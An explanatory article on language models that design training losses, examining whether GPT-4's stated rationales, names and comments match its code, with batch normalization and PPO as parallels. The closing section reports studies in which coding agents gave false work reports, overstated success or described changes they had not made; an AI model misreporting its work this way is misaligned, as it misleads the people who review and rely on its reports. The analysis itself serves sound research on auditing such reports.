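# Readable code and stated rationales of training objectives proposed by language models

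## How a language model proposes a training objective

A training objective, or loss function, is the formula that training minimizes. At each step, an algorithm computes the loss on some examples and adjusts the model's weights to lower it, so the loss determines what the model learns. For most of the history of machine learning, people designed these formulas themselves, usually from a theory of what the model should learn. Since 2024, researchers have also used language models to design them. The language model writes a loss as a few lines of code and explains in plain words why it should work. The researchers' software trains another model with that loss and returns the result as a single number, and the language model then proposes the next loss.

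The code takes a minute to read and comes with a stated reason, so a person who has to approve such a loss may well assume the reason explains why the loss succeeded. Whether it does depends on how the search works and on when each piece of text was written.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Many of these losses use preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which a rater preferred. Developers train a chatbot on these pairs after it has learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers.

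A language model gives every possible answer a probability. Programmers work with the logarithm of that probability, because the log-probability of a whole answer is simply the sum over its tokens (the word pieces that the model produces one at a time). A preference loss compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the model from which training started, through one quantity, the log-ratio difference ρ:

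ρ = (rise in the preferred answer's log-probability) − (rise in the rejected answer's log-probability)

Both rises are measured from the starting model, so ρ is zero when training begins. Suppose training raises the preferred answer's log-probability from −200 to −195 and lowers the rejected answer's from −190 to −205. The first has risen by 5 and the second has fallen by 15, so ρ is 20. Averaged over a 200-token answer, that is only 0.1 per token.

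ρ can be high even when the preferred answer has become less likely. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 25, ρ is again 20. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) reports that in early experiments with a standard preference loss, both answers became less likely and the model's text degenerated.

The standard loss is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, retrace the derivation, and it goes roughly as follows. Older methods first train a reward model on human preferences. They then train the language model to earn a high reward while paying a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from its starting point. For any given reward there is a known best solution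 to that problem: each answer's starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the solution gives the reward of an answer as β times the rise in its log-probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtract the rewards of the two answers in a pair and the prompt term cancels, which leaves βρ. A common model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that a rater prefers the first answer at 1/(1 + exp(−βρ)). DPO's loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

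log(1 + exp(−βρ))

The table shows this calculation at three points, along with two other functions of βρ that recur in the searches: the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βρ), and the exponential loss, exp(−βρ).

| βρ | Implied probability that the rater prefers the preferred answer | DPO loss | Hinge loss | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.313 | 2 | 2.718 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
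| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0 | 0.368 |

DPO's loss falls as ρ rises, so training raises ρ. Raising βρ from −1 to 0 lowers the loss by 0.62, but raising it from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by only 0.38. A pair that the model has in the wrong order therefore changes the weights more than a pair it has in the right order. With the hinge loss, a pair stops changing the weights once βρ reaches 1.

β sets how far the model has to move for the same effect. At β = 0.05, βρ reaches 1 only when ρ is 20; at β = 0.5, a ρ of 2 is enough. A larger β thus lets the loss flatten out sooner and keeps the model nearer its starting point.

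The losses in all three columns follow the same recipe and differ only in the function they apply to βρ. Tang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that almost any function could be used there, which leaves very many candidates and little theory for choosing among them.

### The search by Lu and colleagues

The method goes back to this 2024 experiment, although its parts were older. Other groups had already used language models to write reward functions for particular simulated environments, and the FunSearch project had alternated between programs proposed by a model and automatic scores in order to attack mathematical problems. Lu and colleagues turned the loop on general-purpose preference losses. One round went like this:

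1. The researchers gave GPT-4 the role of a machine learning researcher who is testing loss functions. They described the four inputs (the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer, under the model in training and under the starting model), fixed β at 0.05, and asked for creativity and references to earlier literature. They did not name the benchmark. GPT-4 learned only that a "fitness" would reflect performance on some downstream task and that its goal was to maximize it.
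2. They showed it the code of four known losses with their scores, among them DPO at 7.8875, the hinge loss at 7.88125 and a squared loss at 7.84.
3. GPT-4 replied with three fields, in this order: "thought", for its reasoning in designing the next function; "name"; and "code".
4. Unit tests checked that the code ran and returned valid output, such as one loss value per pair. When a test failed, GPT-4 got the error message and tried again.
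5. A valid loss took the place of DPO in an existing training recipe. The model in training was a version of Gemma, Google's open model with 7 billion parameters, which had already learned from example answers. Data, learning rate and everything else stayed the same. A run took about 30 minutes on eight GPUs.
6. The trained model then answered MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions from various disciplines. GPT-4, now in the role of judge, graded the answers from 0 to 10, and the average was the search score.
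7. The researchers sent that one number back with a request for the next loss.

The company Sakana AI and groups at Oxford and Cambridge evaluated about 100 losses in this way, which by our calculation took about 50 hours of training on eight GPUs. The team used GPT-4 to see what a frontier model could do, but Sakana AI says Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3 could also write usable losses.

GPT-4 received only a score, such as 7.709, with no learning curves, sample answers or breakdown by type of question. The score was also a coarse measure for comparing losses. The best loss found in the search scored 7.978 and DPO scored 7.888, a gain of 0.090. But a public model that others had trained with the same DPO formula scored 7.810, which is 0.078 below the researchers' own DPO model. Two models trained with the same loss can therefore differ by almost as much as the best discovered loss improved on DPO.

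Even so, returning the scores to the model helped in a pilot on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. When Lu and colleagues ran the loop without the scores, the proposals did worse and the model failed to refine its earlier ideas.

The published log of one run contains 18 proposals (own count). Four failed the unit tests, the other 14 went on to training, and one of those scored above DPO. The researchers picked the log-ratio modulated loss (LRML), a blend of the logistic and exponential losses, from the wider search and named it DiscoPOP. They chose it for its unusual shape and its consistent results on other tasks, although it did not have the highest search score.

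### Searches since 2024

By 2026 the loop had become common. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) call it "a standard technique" in *AutoPref* and claim novelty only for applying it to preference losses for routing and scheduling problems. A survey, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), describes algorithm discovery by language models as the fastest-growing part of its field and cites a catalogue of over 180 papers, though these cover all kinds of algorithms, not just training objectives.

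Many of the newer searches start from reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs, and often from group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Here the model writes several answers to one prompt and a checker gives each a reward, for instance 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

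Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about 2.65, and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation gives 2.47 and −0.35.) If four of the eight were correct, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success extra weight. When all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

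In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from GRPO with groups of eight and tested 63 variants that Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed. In *RLDISCOVER*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) let a language model rewrite up to five components of three established reinforcement learning algorithms, including the losses. They report a higher average return on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. Scores in *RLDISCOVER* can be far noisier than MT-Bench scores. One evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three training runs that differed only in the random seed.

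The search has also expanded beyond the loss. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents chose the data, the training methods and the order of stages for a small open model. After 104 hours, the model scored 67.3 on the development tests, compared with 66.5 for the version its maker had tuned. The agents achieved this mostly by recombining known methods. In such a search, the loss is one choice among many, and no single formula accounts for the result.

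### Four kinds of text around a loss

During such a search, the model writes about losses both before and after they are tested. In the log of Lu and colleagues, for example, GPT-4's second proposal, a loss whose margin varied from pair to pair, scored 7.519. GPT-4's next "thought" begins with a reflection, an explanation of a result after the test. The adaptive margin had not helped, GPT-4 wrote, perhaps because it introduced too much variability. The same "thought" then gives a stated rationale for the third proposal, which is a reason the model gives for a loss before anyone has tested it. GPT-4 wrote that adding the logistic and hinge losses together would encourage a larger margin on correct decisions and keep a soft, probabilistic reading.

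The model then gives the name, "combined_logistic_hinge_loss", and the code. In the next proposal, the code also has comments, such as "Emphasize logistic loss more" beside a line that sets a weight to 2. Names and comments describe what the code does and need not include a reason it would help. The last kind of text, post-hoc analysis, came after the search. The researchers plotted DiscoPOP and its slope, trained with other values of β, and looked at which training pairs fell on the oddest part of the curve.

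| Text | Writer | Moment | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rationale | Proposing model | Before the test | Training runs that measure or remove the mechanism it names |
| Name and code comments | Proposing model | Together with the code | The code itself |
| Reflection | A language model | After the score | The recorded scores; for causes, further runs |
| Post-hoc analysis | People or models | After the search | Calculation on the formula and new experiments |

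Some of the checks take much more work than others. Anyone who reads Python can compare a name with the code, and comparing a reflection with the list of scores takes only arithmetic, but testing a rationale requires training models again.

In the 2024 log, the reflection and the rationale share one field, so a reader has to separate them by hand. The researchers' instructions encouraged this mixing, because the sample "thought" they gave GPT-4 begins with "Based on the previous outputs". Newer systems often keep the two apart by design. Xia and colleagues store the proposal, code, measurements and reflection as separate entries for every algorithm. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also helped to supervise the 2024 experiment, describes a system in which one agent must write down a falsifiable hypothesis and a plan before a second agent works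 on the code. Other agents later run ablations, experiments that remove or change one part to see what it contributed. Li and colleagues instead connect reflection and proposal. After each round, their system writes short notes on what set the winning programs apart and adds them to the next prompt, so that an explanation of old results becomes part of the input for new proposals.

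## What it takes for a rationale to explain a loss's performance

The claim that a loss does well for the reason the model gave rests on five premises, and each needs its own test.

| Premise | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | The loss really trains better models than the baseline does | Repeated training runs with both losses |
| Description | The text describes what the code does | Reading and algebra |
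| Influence | The text influenced the code that the model wrote | Edit or delete the rationale and let the model write the code again |
| Activity | The mechanism that the text names operates during training | Log the relevant quantities during a run |
| Contribution | The gain disappears without that mechanism | Ablation |

### The five tests on one loss

Suppose a language model proposes replacing DPO with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βρ). Its rationale is that the loss is zero for pairs already in the right order by a wide margin, which keeps training from overfitting to them. Suppose a model trained with this loss scores higher than the DPO model.

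To establish that one loss outperforms another, researchers have to train several models with each and compare the average scores, because scores vary from run to run. They should use fresh runs, because a loss that won a search was chosen as the best of many, and luck probably raised its original score.

The description is correct, because the hinge loss is flat once βρ reaches 1. But the rationale leaves out a difference in slope at the start of training. At ρ = 0, the hinge loss has a slope of −β with respect to ρ and DPO's slope is only −β/2, so the hinge loss's gradient is twice as large on every pair. Some optimizers cancel out a constant factor like this, but with others the hinge loss might perform better simply because it starts with larger steps.

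Influence concerns whether the rationale affected the code that the proposing model wrote. In the format Lu and colleagues used, the "thought" comes before the code, so it can affect what the model writes. A researcher could replace the sentence about wide margins with a different idea, have the model write the code many times, and count how often the hinge loss still appears. If the loss appears as often as before, the sentence made little difference. Researchers make similar edits to study step-by-step reasoning in language models.

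The flat part of the hinge loss affects training only if some pairs reach it. At β = 0.05, it begins at ρ = 20. If no pair gets that far, the loss is 1 − βρ throughout training, and a linear loss would have produced the same weights. The rationale would then describe the code accurately but name a mechanism that never operated. One extra line of code, to record the share of pairs with ρ above 20, would show whether this happened.

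If many pairs do pass 20, researchers can run an ablation to measure how much the flat part contributes, replacing the hinge loss with the straight line and training again. If the score falls back to DPO's level, the flat part accounts for the gain; if it falls halfway, the flat part accounts for about half. However, the straight line keeps updating the model on pairs that the hinge loss would have dropped, so the ablation also changes the total size of the updates. A fair comparison needs a suitable learning rate for each version.

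Any of these premises can hold while another fails, except that a mechanism can contribute to a gain only if it operates and the gain exists. A mechanism can operate even if the rationale describes the code inaccurately. For example, a rationale might claim that a term in the code keeps the model near its starting point. The code might have no such term, but the model might stay there anyway because the loss has a gentle slope.

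### Plausible, faithful and correct explanations

People can find a rationale convincing without running any of these tests. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output, which in a loss search is the proposed loss. They argue that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

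A rationale's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, although they have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. In the same way, unfaithful rationales might still help a reviewer pick better losses.

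Whether a rationale is correct depends on the loss and its effects. The philosopher James Woodward's 2003 interventionist account of causation offers a workable definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), C causes E on this account if some possible intervention on C, meaning a manipulation that can affect E only through C, would change E or its probabilities. An explanation should then show how the outcome would have differed if the cause had been different.

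The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Both parts are true, but the first does not explain the second, because he would not have become pregnant without the pills. A rationale explains a loss's performance if changing only the mechanism it names changes the score as the rationale implies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that a randomized trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how it works. Similarly, repeated training runs can show that replacing DPO with another loss raises the score, but not which property of the loss is responsible. To describe a mechanism, researchers usually have to identify the steps between cause and effect, so they need training logs as well as final scores.

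A rationale can be correct even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it didn't influence the model's proposal. For example, a model might write the hinge loss because the prompt contains it, and produce the same code with the rationale deleted, while ablations show that the flat part of the loss produces the gain, as the rationale claims. The idea of ignoring wide margins might instead have led the model to the hinge loss, but if no pair reaches the margin, the flat part has no effect and the rationale is faithful but incorrect. Checking whether a rationale is correct therefore requires an ablation, and checking whether it is faithful requires a separate test of its influence on the proposal.

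Both qualities come in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be strictly faithful, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes. They ask researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs. Similarly, an ablation more often removes part of the gain than all or none of it.

### Batch normalization and internal covariate shift

Explanations by human researchers can fail the same tests. Each layer of a neural network takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Batch normalization rescales these inputs so that, across each batch of training examples, they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) reasoned that the distribution of a layer's inputs keeps changing as the earlier layers learn, which slows training. They called this change "internal covariate shift" and presented their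 method as a way to reduce it. With batch normalization, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

The explanation in the 2015 paper on batch normalization was much weaker than the result. The paper attributes the improvement in training to smaller changes in the distribution of each layer's inputs. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, use this as an example of speculation presented as explanation, and point out that the paper gives no way to measure those changes. A later paper nevertheless called them a "well-known" problem. Lipton and Steinhardt contrast this with the paper that introduced dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. That paper compares dropout with sexual reproduction, but only in a section marked "Motivation".

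In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation that batch normalization helps by keeping the inputs to layers stable. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 that reached a test accuracy of 83% with batch normalization and 80% without it. Then they kept the normalization but added random noise after it, with a mean and variance that changed at every training step. This made the layer inputs less stable than in the unnormalized network, yet the noisy network trained much better than that network and almost as well as the one with normalization and no noise. The same amount of noise kept the unnormalized network from training at all.

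This ablation removes the proposed mechanism, stable inputs, but keeps the method. The benefit remained, so stable inputs cannot account for it, at least in this network.

Santurkar and colleagues also checked whether the mechanism was active. They measured how much a layer's gradient, the direction in which training moves its weights, changed after the earlier layers were updated. Batch normalization often made this change larger. In a 25-layer linear network, the gradients barely changed without batch normalization, but with it, the gradients before and after the update were almost uncorrelated.

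Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so larger steps are safe. In their measurements, it made gradients almost 100 times more predictable, especially early in training. They also proved bounds that support this explanation and found that three other kinds of normalization gave similar smoothness and performance. This is good evidence that smoothness accompanies the benefit, but it is less direct than the noise experiment because they did not remove the smoothness while keeping the normalization.

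One experiment greatly weakened the original explanation of batch normalization's success, but finding the right replacement took more work because other explanations were still plausible. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes that success to training the length and direction of the weights separately. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes an account in which normalization favours shorter paths through a network early in training.

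Ioffe and Szegedy's rationale for batch normalization was probably faithful, since someone worried about the changing distribution of a layer's inputs would naturally try normalizing them. The rationale led them to a very useful method, but it appears to have been wrong about why the method works.

### PPO and the clipping of updates

GRPO is based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017). Such algorithms collect experience with the current policy, the model that chooses actions, and use it to improve that policy. This experience is reliable only for evaluating policies close to the one that collected it. An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), therefore explicitly limited how much each update could change the policy.

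As a simpler safeguard, PPO divides the new probability of each action by the old one and clips this ratio in the loss, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2. Schulman and colleagues explain that clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside that range. Many researchers came to credit clipping for PPO's advantage over TRPO.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the 2017 paper barely described or left out. For instance, the code rescaled rewards, set the initial weights in a special way, and on some tasks lowered the learning rate over time. The researchers tested both update rules with and without such details. The table gives the average rewards on three simulated robot tasks, with at least 80 trained agents behind each average.

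| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO, without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO, with similar details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO, with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping, with similar details | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Hopper, full PPO beats plain TRPO by 470 points, and adding the details to TRPO recovers 423 of them (own calculation). On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beats PPO. On Walker2d, the details alone add 259 points to TRPO and PPO's update rule alone makes no clear difference, but the two together add 501. When the parts depend on each other like this, there may be no single answer to how much of the gain is due to the update rule.

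Engstrom and colleagues also logged the ratios during training on Humanoid. The largest ones regularly exceeded the limit that clipping was meant to encourage. The formula helps explain why. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first step. Once an action's ratio has passed the limit in the direction that training favours, its gradient is zero, so the loss doesn't pull it back. The policy still stayed fairly close to its predecessor on average, but its pattern of movement varied with the implementation details.

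Clipping may still matter. On Walker2d, PPO without clipping scored 425 points below full PPO, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of clipping, because the researchers searched for the best combination of details for the version without clipping but used a standard combination for full PPO. Some later accounts omit these qualifications. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that PPO without clipping performs "indistinguishably" from the full algorithm, which is too strong for Walker2d.

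The same survey also cites a study of 250,000 agents in which three implementation choices accounted for most of the variation in results, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". A search for new losses typically inserts each one into a fixed training recipe, so a loss may score well because it happens to suit the recipe's learning rate. A rationale that discusses only the formula does not account for this fit.

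### Whether the standard is too strict

It may seem unfair to hold language models to this standard, since human researchers often fail to meet it. Batch normalization was useful for years before anyone had a good account of why it worked. Some early readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's paper raised a similar objection, that a faster, messier process might produce more progress overall. A breakthrough image classifier of 2012, for example, combined several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary. But its results were so important, and its experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it.

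Lipton and Steinhardt accept much of this. They treat their recommendations as strong heuristics, and would rather see an idea published than held back. They also say that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. For example, if two parts of a loss each produce the same benefit, removing either one alone changes nothing. They mainly ask authors to separate what they have shown from what they suspect, which often takes only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing.

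The five premises are consistent with that position. Someone who only wants to use a loss needs evidence of the gain and can treat the rationale as a guess. The other premises matter when someone relies on the rationale itself, such as to predict how the loss will behave with a larger model or different data. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work, which is also fair to ask of any rationale, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

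Testing can also take little compute in a small search. At half an hour per run, as in Lu and colleagues, five runs each for DPO, a new loss and an ablated version would take 7.5 hours on the same eight GPUs, compared with about 50 hours for the search (own calculation). Five runs each would be a start, though they may be too few to detect a small difference. The objection is stronger for very large models, where even one extra training run may take too much compute. In that case, reviewers can still ask for logs and treat the rationale as untested.

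There is also reason to judge rationales from a search more strictly than the rationale in a single human paper. A search produces a rationale for every proposal but selects losses by score alone, so a wrong rationale attached to a good loss survives as easily as a right one.

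## Do names, comments and rationales describe the code?

Lu and colleagues printed the code of seven discovered losses and the log of one run, which is enough to test whether GPT-4's wording describes its code. The comparisons and calculations for these losses are our own.

Some names describe the code exactly. The "Combined Exponential + Logistic Loss" is half of the exponential loss plus half of DPO's logistic loss. Other names describe the code badly, including the name of the loss with the highest search score.

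The excerpts below shorten the code. In them, `rho` stands for the log-ratio differences of the pairs in a batch, `logistic(x)` for log(1 + exp(−x)), `hinge(x)` for max(0, 1 − x), and `sigmoid(x)` for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

### Quantile losses without a quantile

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data falls. The median, for example, is the 0.5 quantile. Three of the seven losses have "quantile" in their names, but none of the three computes one.

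The top scorer, at 7.978, is the "Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss" (DBAQL). Its code comes down to this:

```
moving_quantile = 0.5 + 0.01 * (sigmoid(mean(rho)) - 0.5)
blend = sigmoid(variance(rho))
loss = blend * logistic(beta * rho / 0.9)
       + (1 - blend) * exp(-0.9 * beta * rho)
```

The first line has no effect, because no later line uses `moving_quantile`. GPT-4 put a comment above it about calculating "an adaptive quantile based on a moving target", so a reader who saw only the name and the comments would probably think the quantile was the central idea. Lu and colleagues leave the quantile out of their formula for DBAQL but keep the name.

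The blend depends on the variance of ρ instead. In the experiment, each GPU handled two pairs at a time, so the variance was half the squared difference between the two values of ρ.

| Gap between the two values of ρ | Variance | Weight of the logistic part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.9997 |

Training therefore starts with an equal mix of the two losses. But the exponential part contributes little once the gap reaches 4, which is only 0.02 per token on a 200-token answer. The remaining loss, log(1 + exp(−βρ/0.9)), is DPO with β raised from 0.05 to about 0.056.

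Before that point, the code has a side effect that neither the name nor the comments mention. The blend depends on the log-probabilities of the model being trained, so training can also lower the loss by changing the blend. Near ρ = 0, the logistic loss is about 0.69 and the exponential loss is about 1. A wider gap between the two pairs shifts weight to the logistic loss, which lowers the total. When the gap is 1, this side effect contributes about four times as much to the gradient as the ordinary push towards the preferred answer. On the pair with the lower ρ, it opposes that push, and the model moves towards the rejected answer. At a gap of 3, the ordinary push is stronger again, and at 4 the side effect has almost gone.

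Only the "dynamic blended" part of DBAQL's name is therefore a fair description, since "adaptive quantile" doesn't fit the code. The name also makes the loss look more different from DPO than it is. The gain of 0.090 over DPO must come from the early phase, an 11% higher β, or chance. DBAQL's lead did not carry over to a second chat benchmark.

The "Adaptive Quantile Loss" (AQL) came second, with 7.953:

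```
moving_quantile = 0.5 + 0.01 * (sigmoid(mean(rho)) - 0.5)
q = sigmoid(-beta * (rho - moving_quantile))
loss = q * logistic(beta * rho) + (1 - q) * hinge(beta * rho)
```

AQL uses its "moving quantile", but the value barely changes. Every call starts it at 0.5, so it carries nothing over between batches. Within a call, the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, which keeps `moving_quantile` between 0.495 and 0.505. Fixing it at 0.5 would change the weight `q` by less than 0.0001.

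It also isn't a quantile, because the code subtracts 0.5, the median's rank, from ρ as though it were the median's value. If every pair in a batch had a ρ near 20, the median would be near 20, but the code would still subtract about 0.5. The "Adaptive Quantile Feedback Loss", in fourth place, calculates its "quantile" from an average and a standard deviation, and would get about 0.05 for the same batch.

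Without the quantile, AQL is a blend of the logistic and hinge losses in which the hinge part gains weight as ρ rises. In the published log, GPT-4 wrote almost the same formula but gave a different rationale, "annealing", a gradual switch from the logistic to the hinge loss over training. That version used `sigmoid(-rho)` and `sigmoid(rho)` as the weights. AQL differs only in the offset of 0.5 and in the factor β, which makes the transition 20 times more gradual. The annealed version scored 7.669, well below AQL.

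The formulas show that the annealed loss and the quantile loss are two settings of one idea, although a reviewer going by the names would count them as two ideas. A useful experiment would vary the steepness of the transition between them.

### Words about time

In the published log, GPT-4 proposed a "decaying weights" loss. Its rationale was to give more importance to the model's recent decisions, which might fit the current state of the model better. The code does this, where `n` is the number of pairs in the batch:

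```
w = 0.9 ** [n-1, ..., 1, 0]
loss = w * logistic(beta * rho) / sum(w)
```

The last pair in the batch gets the highest weight. But the pairs come from a dataset fixed before training began, and the model being trained wrote none of the answers, so a pair's position in the batch is unrelated to how recent a decision is.

The weights also differ very little. With two pairs per GPU they are 0.9 and 1, or 0.474 and 0.526 after division by their sum. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would make the loss half of plain DPO, and AdamW, the optimizer Lu and colleagues used, largely cancels a constant factor like this. The loss is therefore close to DPO, and its score of 7.872 is 0.016 below DPO's.

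The setup makes this kind of mismatch likely. The loss function receives four log-probabilities for each pair in the current batch, but no count of training steps and no values from earlier batches. GPT-4 was also prompted to keep extra hyperparameters as constants inside the function. A loss with these inputs cannot favour recent decisions, follow a moving average or change on a schedule. A reader can see this from the function's list of inputs, without reading the formula.

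GPT-4 described the annealed loss more accurately. Its rationale said it would "simulate" the schedule by giving pairs with a low ρ more of the logistic loss, as a stand-in for early training. The substitution is stated openly, and the code comments describe it correctly. The rationale also contains a smaller error: it said the weights would change linearly, but the code uses a sigmoid.

### Temperature scaling

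Another proposal in the log divides ρ by a "temperature" of 2 before applying the logistic loss:

log(1 + exp(−β × ρ/2)) = log(1 + exp(−(β/2) × ρ))

The right-hand side is DPO with β halved to 0.025. GPT-4 described it as a technique from model calibration that softens probabilities and might help where overconfidence is undesirable.

This describes the line of code correctly, since dividing any given ρ by 2 moves the implied probability closer to one half. But the comparison with calibration is misleading. Calibration rescales the outputs of a finished classifier, whose weights no longer change. Here the division happens during training, which can undo it by doubling ρ. To reach an implied probability of 0.73, DPO at β = 0.05 needs a ρ of 20, and the tempered loss needs 40. The tempered loss therefore keeps pushing the model further from its starting point, which makes it a poor choice for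 reducing overconfidence.

How far the model actually moves depends on the length of training and the learning rate. But a reader who recognises the formula can use what researchers already know about low values of β instead of treating the loss as new.

### A rationale that matches its code

The one loss in the log that beat DPO, with a score of 7.941, fits its rationale much better. GPT-4 called it the "performance adaptive decay" loss (PADLL). It wanted to give less weight to badly mismatched choices, on the hypothesis that these might be outliers or errors. The code follows this closely:

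```
wrong = 1 if rho < 0 else 0
loss = 0.9 * (1 - 0.5 * wrong) * logistic(beta * rho)
```

A negative ρ means that training has so far moved the model towards the rejected answer. The code gives these pairs a weight of 0.45 and all others 0.9, which halves the loss on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

The gradients change as the rationale implies. Under DPO, a pair at βρ = −1 has 2.7 times the gradient of a pair at βρ = 1. Under PADLL the ratio is only 1.4, and no wrongly ordered pair has a larger gradient than a pair at ρ = 0. This would limit the damage from a pair whose answers a rater had mixed up, whereas DPO's gradient grows as the model more strongly favors the answer labeled worse.

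Even here, two words are inaccurate. GPT-4 wrote of "heavily" mismatched choices, but the code applies the same reduction when ρ is −0.01 as when it is −100. The name refers to decay, but nothing in the code decays. The name and the 0.9 are probably left over from the decaying-weights loss that GPT-4 had proposed just before. Neither error affects the main idea, so the description premise holds for PADLL, whatever the reason for its score.

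### How often coding agents misdescribe their work

These losses come from a single experiment with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Studies of newer systems are much larger, but they cover general programming and research code instead of training objectives.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel, an audit of papers written by five AI research systems. Each system wrote 15 papers on five optimization problems, such as placing language models on GPUs. A language model compared each paper's method section with the submitted code several times, and the audit used the majority verdict. Only a fundamentally different algorithm counted as a mismatch.

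By this lenient standard, the text matched the code in 39 of the 75 papers (own sum). Individual systems ranged from 3 of 15 to 14 of 15. The authors advise against comparing Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 with the other systems on this check, because their setup encouraged extra tuning code that the judge flagged. Excluding that system, the text matched the code in 34 of 60 papers.

All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the differences probably come mostly from how each system organizes the work. In the system with 3 matches, the agent that wrote the paper could not see the solution's logic and made up algorithm names from records of the experiments. The system with 14 matches, which is the authors' own, checks the claims in a draft against the evidence. Its one failure was a paper that described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with a search guided by a language model, although the code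 was a fixed routing rule that called no language model.

This cause partly applies to losses. GPT-4 named each loss before writing its code, so the name describes the plan, which the code may not match. A mismatch is probably more likely in newer systems where separate agents write the hypothesis and the code, unless someone compares the two afterwards.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents gave programmers after a task. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or unsupported by the agent's own records. They call such claims "unfaithful", referring to the claims' accuracy rather than, as Jacovi and Goldberg do, to the reasoning behind an output. In one case, an agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user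 pressed a "Load more" button. Like the unused quantile in DBAQL, this mismatch is easy to see in the code.

The 37% rate does not carry over to losses, because the reports include claims of success or completion and a rationale written before the test does not. Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which checks agents' final reports against their records, found the same tendency. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

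Faulty technical explanations, which made up 12% of the 339 claims, are a better comparison. In most of these, the agent presented a cause as established when its observations had not isolated it. For example, an agent blamed silent audio on one component of a processing chain, although nothing it had observed singled out that component. Because the 12% is a share of known errors, it doesn't measure how often agents' explanations are wrong.

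Other studies report much lower rates, using cruder measures. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes with a description for the reviewer). They found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of them, with rates ranging from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. The most common type, at 45%, was a description of changes the agent had not made.

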